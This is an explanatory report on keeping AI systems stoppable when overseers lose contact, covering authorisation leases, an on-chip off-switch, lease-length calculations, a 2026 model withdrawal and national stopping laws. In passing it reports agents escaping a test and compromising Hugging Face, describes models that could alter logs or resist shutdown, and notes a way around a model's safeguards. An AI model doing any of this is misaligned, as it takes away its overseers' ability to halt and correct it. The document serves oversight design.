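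A closely related difficulty in computer science is the coordinated attack problem, or two generals problem. Two generals camped on opposite sides of an enemy can win only if they attack together, but they communicate by messengers whom the enemy may capture. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalised the problem in 1978, and it became the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

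The proof starts from the shortest exchange of messages that would let both generals attack safely, assuming one exists. Whoever sends the last message cannot know whether it arrived, so that general must attack either way. The other general must then also attack either way, or one of them would sometimes attack alone. The exchange would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest. Only an exchange with no messages would avoid this contradiction, and the problem rules that out by assuming that neither general attacks without hearing from the other.

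In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses explained the result by proving that the generals can attack only if the attack is common knowledge. This means that both know about it, each knows that the other knows, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Each messenger who arrives adds a level, but no number of messengers can complete the series. *Common knowledge revisited* concludes that generals who follow any correct procedure never attack.

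An overseer is in a better position than the generals because the overseer and the server do not have to act together. The server can stop as soon as the command arrives, even if London never finds out. The overseer can also keep resending the command, because repeating it does no harm once the model has stopped.

Repeating a stop command works well on a degraded link. Suppose that half of all messages are lost in each direction, independently of one another. One attempt has a 50% chance of stopping the model and a 25% chance of producing a confirmation. After 20 attempts, there is about a one in a million chance that no command has arrived and about a 0.3% chance that no confirmation has come back. An overseer in London who had heard nothing by then could be fairly sure that the model had stopped, provided that messages were still getting through at that rate. In a partition, no messages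 get through, so repetition doesn't help, and the overseer can't tell from the silence which situation they are in.

The overseer should be sure that the faulty model in Bahrain has stopped before starting a corrected copy in Frankfurt and sending the bank's customers there. If the old model is still running, some customers will keep getting its answers, and both models may change the same accounts. An overseer who has heard nothing should therefore assume that the old model is running until someone who can see it reports otherwise. A phone call to the data centre could confirm whether it has stopped, if calls to Bahrain do not depend on the same cables.

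### What stored logs can recover

When the link returns, the overseer can use logs to answer many of the questions it could not answer during the outage, but only if the data centre kept them. The logs may record when the stop command arrived, when the model stopped, and what it did in between.

Outposts store performance data and logs on site for up to seven days and send them to the region after reconnection. If the break lasts longer, some of the data may disappear. Until May 2025 the limit was a few hours, according to AWS. AWS also stores the control records of Kubernetes clusters that run entirely on an Outpost, and staff on site can watch those clusters directly during the break.

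Seven days of storage is short compared with the time cable repairs take. The median wait before a repair begins is eight days, and Tonga went without its cable for 38. If a partition lasted that long, a store with room for seven days of records could not hold those from the other 31 days.

These stores cover the operation of the machines. Providers keep users' conversations under separate rules, which Ansari lists. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. OpenAI lets approved customers choose no retention, which would leave no conversations to recover. In June 2026 Anthropic was requiring 30 days' retention for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

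A retention period that suits normal operation may be too short for a partition. If a data centre deleted conversations after 30 days and the partition lasted 38, conversations from the first eight days would be gone when investigators regained access. The provider could suspend deletion as soon as the link failed, but it would then keep customers' data longer than promised.

A small service can send its logs fairly easily once the link is repaired. At a million requests a day, 38 days of text come to 304 gigabytes, which would take just under seven hours to send at 100 Mbit/s. At a billion requests a day, the total is 304 terabytes, which would take almost three days at 10 Gbit/s if nothing else used the line. The line is unlikely to be that free just after a repair.

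Even complete logs cover only what happened inside the logged system. In layout (c), they may show that the model started a script on a computer in a third country, but not what the script did afterwards. An intruder with administrator rights in the data centre, or a model that had acquired those rights, could also have altered the logs while nobody outside was receiving copies.

The logs also show what a model did more reliably than why it did it. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers differ in how they store or display this text. Ansari notes that the text does not always reflect the computation that produced the answer.

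Logs can't undo harm done while the link is down. If a model that advises doctors began recommending a wrong dose on the second day of a 38-day cable outage, a hospital could use the logs to find every patient affected, but the search would start 36 days after the error began.

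## Should an AI system stop when it loses contact with its overseers?

An overseer who has lost contact with a model can no longer decide whether it runs, so whoever builds the system has to decide in advance. The builder can either let the model run until someone orders it to stop or let it run only while someone keeps giving permission.

Most cloud services keep running when their controls fail, and AWS advises its customers to build systems that do so. When AWS's server leases expired in October 2025, the virtual machines on those servers kept running.

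A dead-man's switch stops a system when a regular signal fails to arrive. An authorisation lease is a version that tolerates short outages. The overseer approves a fixed period of operation, perhaps a week, and the system stops when that period ends unless the overseer has renewed the approval. A long outage therefore stops the system without anyone having to reach it.

### Trains, drones and weapons

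In the nineteenth century, railways had to choose whether a train's brakes should come on when their connection failed. On some early trains the driver braked by creating suction in a pipe that ran the length of the train. If the pipe parted, the carriages behind the break lost that brake. In June 1889 a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and the crew uncoupled the rear carriages so that the engine could take the front ones on. The rear carriages, left with only a handbrake, rolled back into another train, and about 80 people died. Within months Parliament required passenger trains to have brakes that come on automatically when the connection fails. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the United States Congress in 1893 required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, which act along the whole train.

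Modern trains usually use air brakes. A pipe full of compressed air runs along the train, and each car carries its own tank of air. When the pressure in the pipe drops, a valve on each car lets air from the tank push the brakes on. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe, and a torn pipe has the same effect. Detached cars therefore stop without a signal, using the air they already carry.

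A train can usually stop safely, but an aircraft can't safely shut down in mid-air, so lost-link procedures for drones aim for predictable behaviour. A consumer drone that loses its radio link typically hovers, lands or flies back to where it took off, depending on its settings. Operators of larger unmanned aircraft plan a route for the aircraft to follow if the link fails, so that air traffic controllers know where it will go.

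Procedures for lost contact can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone, the Fire Scout, lost its control link on a test flight from Maryland, and a software fault kept it from following its programmed procedure. It entered restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control.

A hosted AI system that only answers questions resembles the train, while one that controls moving equipment may resemble the aircraft. Anthropic's rule for equipment that could injure people allows either response to a lost connection.

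U.S. military rules used to answer this question more specifically than they do now. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also known as Directive 3000.09, included a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, meaning weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. If communications failed, such a weapon could still attack those targets but could not choose new ones. An AI agent under a similar rule would finish the tasks its user had approved and start no others.

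The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, omits that clause. Designers must now ensure that a weapon completes its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. The department counts degraded communications as a possible cause of failure, but states that minimising failures does not mean never attacking.

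The time and area limits work much like a lease. A commander gives authority in advance, and it expires whether or not anyone can reach the weapon.

Dropping the 2012 clause probably changed less than it seems to have. A remotely operated weapon that began choosing its own targets when its link failed would have an autonomous mode. Under the 2023 text, three senior officials must approve a weapon with such a mode before development and again before use, with a few exceptions, such as some supervised defences against incoming attacks. Even while the 2012 clause was in force, three senior officials could approve a weapon that did not comply with it.

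There is also a military argument for continuing. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and security, argues that autonomous weapons are becoming critical because the United States is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific in which it would lack reliable communications. If these weapons stopped whenever they lost contact, an enemy could disable them by jamming their radio links.

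The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and review it every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the deadline fell in early September. No new version appears to be public. The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it has never applied to an ordinary hosted model.

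### An off-switch inside the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for a dead-man's switch on AI hardware. Every AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits, called security blocks. Each block would do a minor but essential job, such as routing data, only while it had permission. It would get permission in five steps.

1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser.
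2. If the authoriser agrees to continued use, it signs a licence for that nonce with a secret key.
3. The block checks the signature with a matching public key built into its circuits. It also checks that the licence is for the right nonce, so an old licence is useless.
4. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to a counter called the usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.
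5. The block subtracts one for each operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

The licence expires by default because an off signal may never arrive. Petrie has in mind chips in unknown locations, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. After a cable cut, overseers would normally know where the data centre is, but they would have the same difficulty sending it a command. Petrie's design, like the air brake, would not require one.

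Petrie also considers network failures while the chips are in legitimate use. Licences should last long enough, for example several days, for people to restore communication another way. In an emergency, the nonces and licences could travel by satellite, or someone could carry them on a storage device.

The amount of data is modest. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes, apparently for each chip, so a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to send out about a gigabyte, which would take just over two hours over a satellite link of 1 megabit per second. The licences coming back would take about nine hours, because a standard signature of the type Petrie uses is four times as long as a nonce. A courier could carry the data on a memory stick but would have to make two trips, one with the nonces and one with the licences, so the lease would need to be long enough for both.

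The allowance is measured in operations, not days, so during an outage a chip working at half speed would run for twice as long on the same licence. The allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, so a data centre that lost both its electricity and its connection could not restart its chips until new licences arrived. This avoids the problem of virtual machines restarting by themselves after someone has cut the power, but it would also make a brief power failure much worse for customers.

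The switch also acts on the chip rather than on a particular model, so a chatbot for tourists and an agent with access to a power company's computers would both stop if they ran on the same chips. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for specific model weights or approved tasks.

A lease protects against lost contact, but it also depends on the authoriser knowing when to refuse renewal. Perez describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, in a test with reduced safeguards, found a way to communicate with one another and reached the open internet. Some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. If the agents had been running on a lease, OpenAI would probably have renewed it during those four days, because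 it had no reason yet to refuse.

Petrie has proposed this design but not built it. Chips take years to design and make, and replacing those already in use takes longer still. The leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and a fault in the security blocks could disable chips by accident. Some owners might object to sending data out of data centres they deliberately keep off the internet. Petrie earlier proposed a version in firmware, the basic software built into a device. It would use security hardware found in existing chips, so it could be ready sooner.

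### How long should a lease last?

A short lease stops a dangerous system sooner, but it also interrupts harmless systems more often. Suppose that outages cutting all contact between a data centre and its authoriser happen r times a year. Suppose also that the authoriser renews the lease so often that it is almost full when an outage begins. If the lease lasts L days, the system stops only in outages longer than L:

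unwanted stops a year = r × the chance that an outage lasts longer than L

The longest that the system can run without new authorisation is L.

Suppose r = 0.5, or one such outage every two years, and outages last 5 days on average. The simplest assumption is that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so contact is equally likely to return on any day, however long the outage has already lasted. The chance that an outage lasts longer than L days is then e^(−L/5). For a one-day lease, that is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, which gives 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 unwanted stops a year.

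Real outage lengths probably have a longer tail, with many short outages and a few very long ones. To see the effect, suppose the rate and the 5-day average stay the same, but nine outages in ten average 2 days and one in ten averages 32.

| Lease | Stops a year, exponential | Days stopped a year, exponential | Stops a year, longer tail | Days stopped a year, longer tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.41 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
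| 7 days | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 30 days | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

If outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, a 30-day lease would cause one unwanted stop in about 800 years. With the longer-tailed distribution, it would cause one in about 50 years, and the average time lost would rise from 9 minutes to 15 hours a year. With leases of a day or a week, the longer tail causes fewer stops, because most outages are shorter, but the stops last much longer. For a one-day lease, the average time lost is about the same under both distributions, but for a seven-day lease it doubles with the longer tail.

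Waits for cable repairs have a long tail, with a median of 8 days and a mean of 22.7. If the lengths of isolating outages followed a lognormal distribution (a common choice for skewed times) with the same median and mean, a system with a 30-day lease would still stop 0.09 times a year, or once every 11 years. This estimate is pessimistic because contact returns once crews have repaired one route, even if others are still down.

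Renewing the lease more often also reduces the number of stops. If the authoriser renewed a seven-day lease only once a week, an outage might begin when the lease had a day left. Assuming outage durations are exponentially distributed, there would then be about 0.27 stops a year instead of 0.12. Renewing every day takes little effort and avoids most of these extra stops.

The value of r varies even more than the length of outages. A data centre with many cables and land routes would lose all contact far less than once in two years, and its unwanted stops would fall in proportion. Degraded links add hardly anything to r, because renewals need so little capacity. However, every failure at the authoriser's end counts towards r, and it would affect all the data centres that relied on that authoriser at the same time. An authoriser outage as long as AWS's in October 2025, which lasted over 14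 hours, would have stopped chips on 12-hour leases worldwide and left those on one-day leases running.

The table gives the losses under each lease but does not identify the best one. To choose one, an overseer has to compare the harm from each day of unsupervised running with the loss from each day of being stopped. If unsupervised running does less harm than stopping, the system should never stop. If it does more, the overseer has to weigh the difference, or net harm, against the one-off loss from shutting down and restarting.

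Suppose that shutting down does one-off harm equal to ten days of the net harm from running without contact. Waiting another day adds one day's net harm, but avoids ten days' worth if contact returns that day. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance that contact will return within a day is above about 10%. If outages are exponential and average 5 days, that chance is always 18%, so the system should keep running. With the longer-tailed distribution, the chance starts higher but falls below 10% after about eight days, because an outage that has lasted that long is probably one of the long ones. The best lease in that case is about eight days, rather than hours or months.

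The calculation assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, but an AI agent may do most of its damage in the first hour. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control partly by time, so that overseers have lost control if they can't halt or reverse an AI system's actions soon enough to prevent serious harm. In their analysis of a generic AI company, based on public documents, they ask whether even a 30-minute delay in monitoring is too long, given how quickly agents act. By that standard, a seven-day lease does little against a fast-moving agent. It is more useful against harms that build up slowly, such as biased decisions by the loan model in Bahrain.

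### The case for stopping by default

People often fail to stop a machine even when they could. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, when his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. A system that stops unless someone keeps it running does not rely on a bystander to stop it.

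Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI, of which 1,213 remained in the final analysis. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the usual obstacle for agents and for physical harms was a lack of technical means, which a lease would supply by stopping the system unless someone renewed it. For informational, economic and societal harms, the obstacle was mostly a lack of legal or institutional authority, and a lease would help only if someone had the right to refuse renewal. These cases are not specifically about lost contact, but they suggest that a stop often doesn't happen when it depends on someone's decision.

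Carlucci and colleagues combined published safety frameworks and laws to describe a typical AI company. In that description, someone had the authority to expand a model's use, but nobody had clearly stated authority to reduce it. The researchers note that companies may have given someone that authority without disclosing it. With a lease, a model's use would end unless someone with authority approved more of it, so reducing its use would not require anyone to act first.

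The default also affects what an intruder gains from a cable cut. If a system keeps running when it loses contact, an intruder who has taken control of it has a reason to cut off its overseers, and so does a model that resists being stopped. Perez regards this resistance as the main difference between AI agents and older machines, because a capable agent might find a way around an attempt to halt it. With a lease, cutting off the overseers would gain at most the remaining days of the allowance. An intruder would then have a reason to keep the connection open, which would give the overseers a chance to notice the intrusion.

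### Hospitals and utilities need continuity

A hospital that uses a model to read scans, or a power company that uses one to predict demand, may need it most during a disaster that has also broken the cables. An abrupt stop can itself cause harm. Perez notes that an unnecessary emergency stop on an escalator can injure riders, and that some industrial plants can shut down safely only in a planned sequence.

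A lease that only someone abroad could renew matters to a hospital only if the model is on the hospital's side of the cable break, because otherwise the hospital loses the service anyway. In that case, the lease would turn a harmless outage into a loss of service, but it could also keep a faulty model from continuing to harm patients while its developer could not reach it.

One reply is that a hospital needs a way to work without the model anyway. The drone strikes on AWS's Gulf data centres stopped services there for months, though no lease was involved. Another is that the hospital's managers would know when the lease was due to expire, so they would have days to move patients' records and staff to other procedures. If outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, the hospital in the example above would lose about 15 hours of service a year on average with a seven-day lease.

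Neither reply justifies the same lease for every system. A model that sorts appointments can do little damage in a month without supervision, and stopping it after a week would probably do more harm than good. An agent with administrator access to the hospital's network is a better candidate for a short lease. Petrie's switch would halt whole chips, however, so the two systems would need separate hardware until someone develops licences for individual models.

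### An attacker could use the switch

If AI systems stop when they lose contact with their overseers, an attacker can turn them off by cutting cables. The attacker would not need to hit a data centre, and could cut the cables with a ship's anchor and call it an accident. The lease calculation does not apply to deliberate cuts, because an attacker chooses when the outage starts and tries to make it last longer than the lease.

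A longer lease makes it harder for an attacker to stop a system by cutting off its overseers. With a 30-day lease, the attacker would have to block every cable, land route, satellite link and courier for a month. Even in Tonga, satellite links restored some contact within days of the eruption and could have carried a renewal. With a one-day lease, an attacker might succeed before anyone had set up a satellite link.

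But the objection still applies where there are few routes. Backup connections remove a motive for attack, and a dead-man's switch partly restores it. A government at war would be especially reluctant to accept this, for the same reason that the American military wants weapons that work without communications. A lease for military systems would have to be longer than a plausible blockade, which might last months, and a lease that long would do little to limit a system that had gone wrong.

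If AI systems keep running when they lose contact with their overseers, an attacker can cut the cables to stop overseers from correcting or halting a model the attacker has already tampered with. An attacker would probably want a power company's forecasting software to stop, but might want an agent that can open circuit breakers to keep running. The safer default therefore depends on what an attacker could do with the system.

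### Whoever holds the keys gains power

If most of the world's AI chips needed licences from one country, that country could switch off another's AI systems by refusing to renew the licences, without sending a command. Petrie leaves open who should authorise use, but mentions domestic regulators and countries that have joined an international agreement as possibilities. Whether any of them could lawfully withhold a licence from a data centre abroad is a separate question.

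Governments already have some of this power. An American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, for example. But Anthropic could challenge that order in public, and copies of open-weight models on other people's servers kept working. A lock in the chip would also affect those copies, because it would work regardless of which model was running.

Petrie's partial answer is to divide the key so that several independent parties have to cooperate to sign a licence. Petrie suggests this mainly to protect against theft, but it would also limit what any one government could do. If five countries each held a share and any three could sign, three would have to refuse in order to stop a data centre. This would also help during an outage, since a data centre that had lost contact with two of the countries could still get its licence from the other three.

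Sharing the key does not remove the conflict between continuity and foreign oversight. Suppose the only two keyholders are the country that hosts a data centre and the developer's country across the sea. If either can renew the licence alone, the host can keep the data centre running through a cable cut, but the developer's country can never stop it by refusing to sign. If both must sign, the developer's country has a veto, but a long cable cut stops the data centre. More signatories would allow compromises between these extremes. But if the parties on the data centre's side of the break can renew the licence by themselves, those on the other side cannot stop the system by withholding their signatures.

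The United States has rejected this kind of dependence for its own armed forces. In the June memorandum, the White House told national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarizes this as a ban on "kill switches" and says the government can end the contract of a supplier that doesn't comply. A lease would be a kill switch in this sense if a company had to renew it, but not if the government renewed it itself.

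The White House also wants these systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor them and correct them when necessary, but it wants to control them itself. The demand followed a dispute in early 2026 in which, Arms Control Today reports, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic. The company had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States.

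Other governments have the same reason to refuse a switch that someone abroad controls. A country that hosts American models might accept a lease for the most dangerous agents if its own regulator held one of the keys. It would be much less likely to accept a lease for all the chips in its hospitals, banks and ministries.

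## Who may order a stop across a border, and does any law provide for an outage?

A government normally cannot send its own officials to switch off a model on foreign servers. It needs legal power over someone who can stop the model, such as the developer, the cloud host or a customer. In June 2026 the United States used such power over Anthropic, and two of the developer's models became unavailable worldwide within hours.

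### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public three days before the order to bar foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The software developer Willison (2026) recorded when that happened by running a script, after the order became public, that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last answered just before 9:58 pm Eastern Time and was unavailable a minute later, four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later. A stop command can cross the world in a fraction of a second, so nearly all of the delay probably went into deciding what to do and preparing the change.

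The models were evidently withdrawn from other companies' servers too, since on 30 June Anthropic promised to restore access on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. On Amazon's Bedrock, model developers have no access to the accounts that run their models, so Amazon presumably had to make the change itself. A cloud region that had lost its connection on the afternoon of the withdrawal might have kept offering Fable 5.

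The procedure gave foreign customers and their governments no formal role. The government sent the order privately to one American company and did not publish it. Foreign customers learned of it from Anthropic's announcement, the news, or an error message with the name of an older model to use instead.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the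 result as a fragile truce.

### Was it legal?

The order was an "is-informed" letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department uses these letters to notify a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often used them for semiconductors, but never to bar every foreign national in the world from a product.

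The main legal question is whether using a model from abroad counts as exporting it. When someone in Nairobi uses a model in Virginia, the model's weights stay in Virginia and only the answers leave. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law already covered it.

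The government could reply that some answers are themselves exports, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, and a model might produce it. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis, however, the letter required a licence for the two models themselves and did not mention particular answers. War on the Rocks reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

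The government's claim would be stronger for a model that runs abroad, as in layout (b), because the developer has to send the weights out of the country, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls. The United States may therefore have its strongest legal claim over the copies it could lose contact with if a cable were cut.

### What a stopping power has to specify

Export controls were not written for stopping AI systems, so Perez looked for rules written for that purpose in forty instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems: the EU AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and a Californian law on labelling AI content.

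The count makes the gap look slightly wider than it is. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on a single subject, companion chatbots, and another twelve are international agreements, technical standards and corporate commitments, most of them voluntary. Nearly half of the remaining fifteen have a binding requirement, but only the EU AI Act, the older of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop an AI system that is already running. The others provide for suspending a service, ending a licence or making a company correct a violation.

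Perez argues that a stopping power must specify four things:

- what it is technically possible to stop, at which point, how quickly, and with what side effects;
- who may order the stop, under what conditions and over whose objections;
- what evidence is enough to justify it;
- whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

In the June withdrawal, it was clear that Anthropic could cut off access, but the company and the government disagreed about who should make the final decision on the model's safety. They also disagreed about whether one narrow way around the safeguards was enough reason to stop a service with hundreds of millions of users.

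A partition makes each of the four harder to settle. In the example of the biased loan model in Bahrain, a cable break would cut the overseer in London off from both the evidence and the people who could stop the model. Bank staff and rejected applicants might notice the bias, but Perez finds that almost every instrument relies on information from the company it regulates, which here could be the developer in London.

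Perez also lists six points at which someone could halt an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. No legal instrument in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, which are the points that people in the data centre could still reach during a partition.

Despite that gap, some authorities may still be able to act lawfully. The fire department in the UAE did not need an AI law to cut the power to Amazon's data centre. Police, courts and safety inspectors have general powers that might also apply, but they would be more likely to use them for a fire than for a model quietly rejecting loans.

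### How the rules would apply in an outage

The next table compares the stopping rules with a European law on outsourced computing that covers outages but not the oversight of AI.

| Rule | Does it apply now? | Who can stop the system or order a stop? | Whom does it reach if the servers are abroad? | Does it mention a lost connection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The person assigned to oversee the system | The provider, which must build in the stop function | No |
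| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | No, same dates | The organisation using the system | Only that organisation's own use | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Yes, since August 2026 | The European Commission | Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU | No |
| Korea, Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Yes | The head of any central government agency | Developers, providers and users, with no mention of those abroad | No |
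| US AI Kill Switch Act | No, it is a bill | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Large providers of advanced models, with no condition on location | No |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Yes, since January 2025 | Financial supervisors, as a last resort | The bank or insurer using the service | It covers disruptions in general |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has rules on stopping high-risk systems, including many that assess loans, sort job applicants or act as safety parts in machines. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act just before then to postpone them. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards and national supervision. According to the law firm Steptoe, the postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 14, 15 and 26. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone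 systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, as the industry federation Leaseurope reports.

Article 14(4)(e) will require providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to let a human overseer interrupt those systems with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt in a safe state, but the Act does not define "safe state". Perez points out that no public authority has the power to press the button.

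The article also does not settle whether the stop button must work when a connection fails. On a narrow reading, a provider complies if the button works in normal conditions. On a broader reading, a button that depends on a single cable does not comply, because it does not reliably let anyone interrupt the system. Article 15 gives the broader reading some support, because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults in their environment, and a broken cable is such a fault.

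Article 15 lets providers choose whether to achieve resilience through redundancy, such as backup plans. A provider could also argue that a system that keeps answering through an outage is more resilient than one that stops. Regulators would have to decide whether resilience includes the ability to halt the system or only the system's ability to keep running.

Under Article 26(5), the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. It must also inform the provider and the authorities. This duty could work well in a partition. Suppose a hospital in Cyprus uses a model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and an American company runs the model in a data centre on the island. If Cyprus lost all its cables, the hospital could still stop using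 the model, but it could not stop other hospitals from using it.

The sequence for reporting a serious incident might cause trouble during an outage. The hospital must inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider is on the far side of the break, the first message won't arrive. The hospital would presumably not have to wait for the cable to be repaired before telling the Cypriot authorities, but the article does not make this clear. Perez recommends informing the provider and the authorities at the same time, which would remove the doubt.

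National authorities can order companies to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, and a recall can include disabling a system in use. The company has up to 15 working days to comply, and the authority acts itself only if the company does not. Many cable repairs take three weeks or less, so a company cut off from its servers might regain access before the deadline, but that would do little for people the system harmed in the meantime.

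The strongest European power covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also demand access to the model for testing. A company that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

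The Commission is unlikely to use this power quickly, because its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office may hold a formal dialogue before requesting any measure, and that the Commission can make a company's promises legally binding instead of ordering a withdrawal. This process is sensible for a persistent risk, but it is much slower than the American letter.

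The Commission's power under Article 93 also applies to the company and the European market, not to servers. If a model ran in a European data centre that had lost its connection to the model's American developer, the developer could receive the Commission's order by other means and still be unable to carry it out. Article 93 does not let the Commission give the order to the data centre's operator instead.

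The Act does give authorities a local contact. Providers outside the EU must generally appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a high-risk system or general-purpose model there. During an outage, a representative in Cyprus could still receive letters but would probably have no login for the servers.

### Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for emergency shutdowns since 2020. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user of intelligent technology to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

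This provision is more useful in an outage than the Commission's power because an official can choose whom to ask. If a foreign developer has lost contact with a model in a Korean data centre, the official could ask the company that provides the service locally or the factory using it. The provision's trigger is also clear and does not depend on the developer's assessment.

However, the trigger covers only physical danger, so the biased loan model would not qualify. The law also doesn't require anyone to build a shutdown function, though the science minister may publish and recommend protective measures to companies, including emergency shutdown. A company without such a function, or unable to reach its servers, might argue that it had good cause not to comply. Perez doubts that the provision would work in a real emergency, because it spreads the power across the whole central government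 without a dedicated body to support it.

Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, adds little. The minister can order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The Act also allows funding for research into how to carry out the older law's emergency shutdown, which suggests the government does not consider that problem solved.

### The American bill

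The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

The bill would bind companies that offer a model to others through a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The model must also have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop. Neither condition depends on where the company or its servers are. A cloud host that sells access to a model, as Amazon does through Bedrock, might be covered along with the developer, but a company that only rents out servers probably would not. The department could investigate abroad only as far as applicable law allowed.

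An order is possible only after an incident. Incidents include loss of control, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Losing contact with a model does not count. Cutting a cable to block a shutdown instruction might count as interference, but a second order would be no more likely to get through.

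The steps after an order also depend on a connection. The company would have to preserve the weights and the system's records, notify users and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this through an audit, the system's data or an on-site inspection. If the servers were abroad and cut off, the company could not honestly confirm that it had carried out the order, and American inspectors would need the host country's permission to visit.

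The bill has no exception for lost contact. It allows fines of up to $20 million for each day that a company violates the emergency provisions, so an outage as long as Tonga's 38 days could in theory cost a company $760 million. The department would have to offer a hearing first and take good-faith efforts into account, so a company that had tried to get through would probably pay far less. The possible fine would still give companies a reason to arrange a second way of reaching their servers.

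The department could also deal with outages directly in the detailed rules that the bill requires it to write within 90 days and update every year. Those rules could specify a stop function that works without the main connection. In writing them, the department would have to consider both the transfer of an operation to a backup system and the risk that a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

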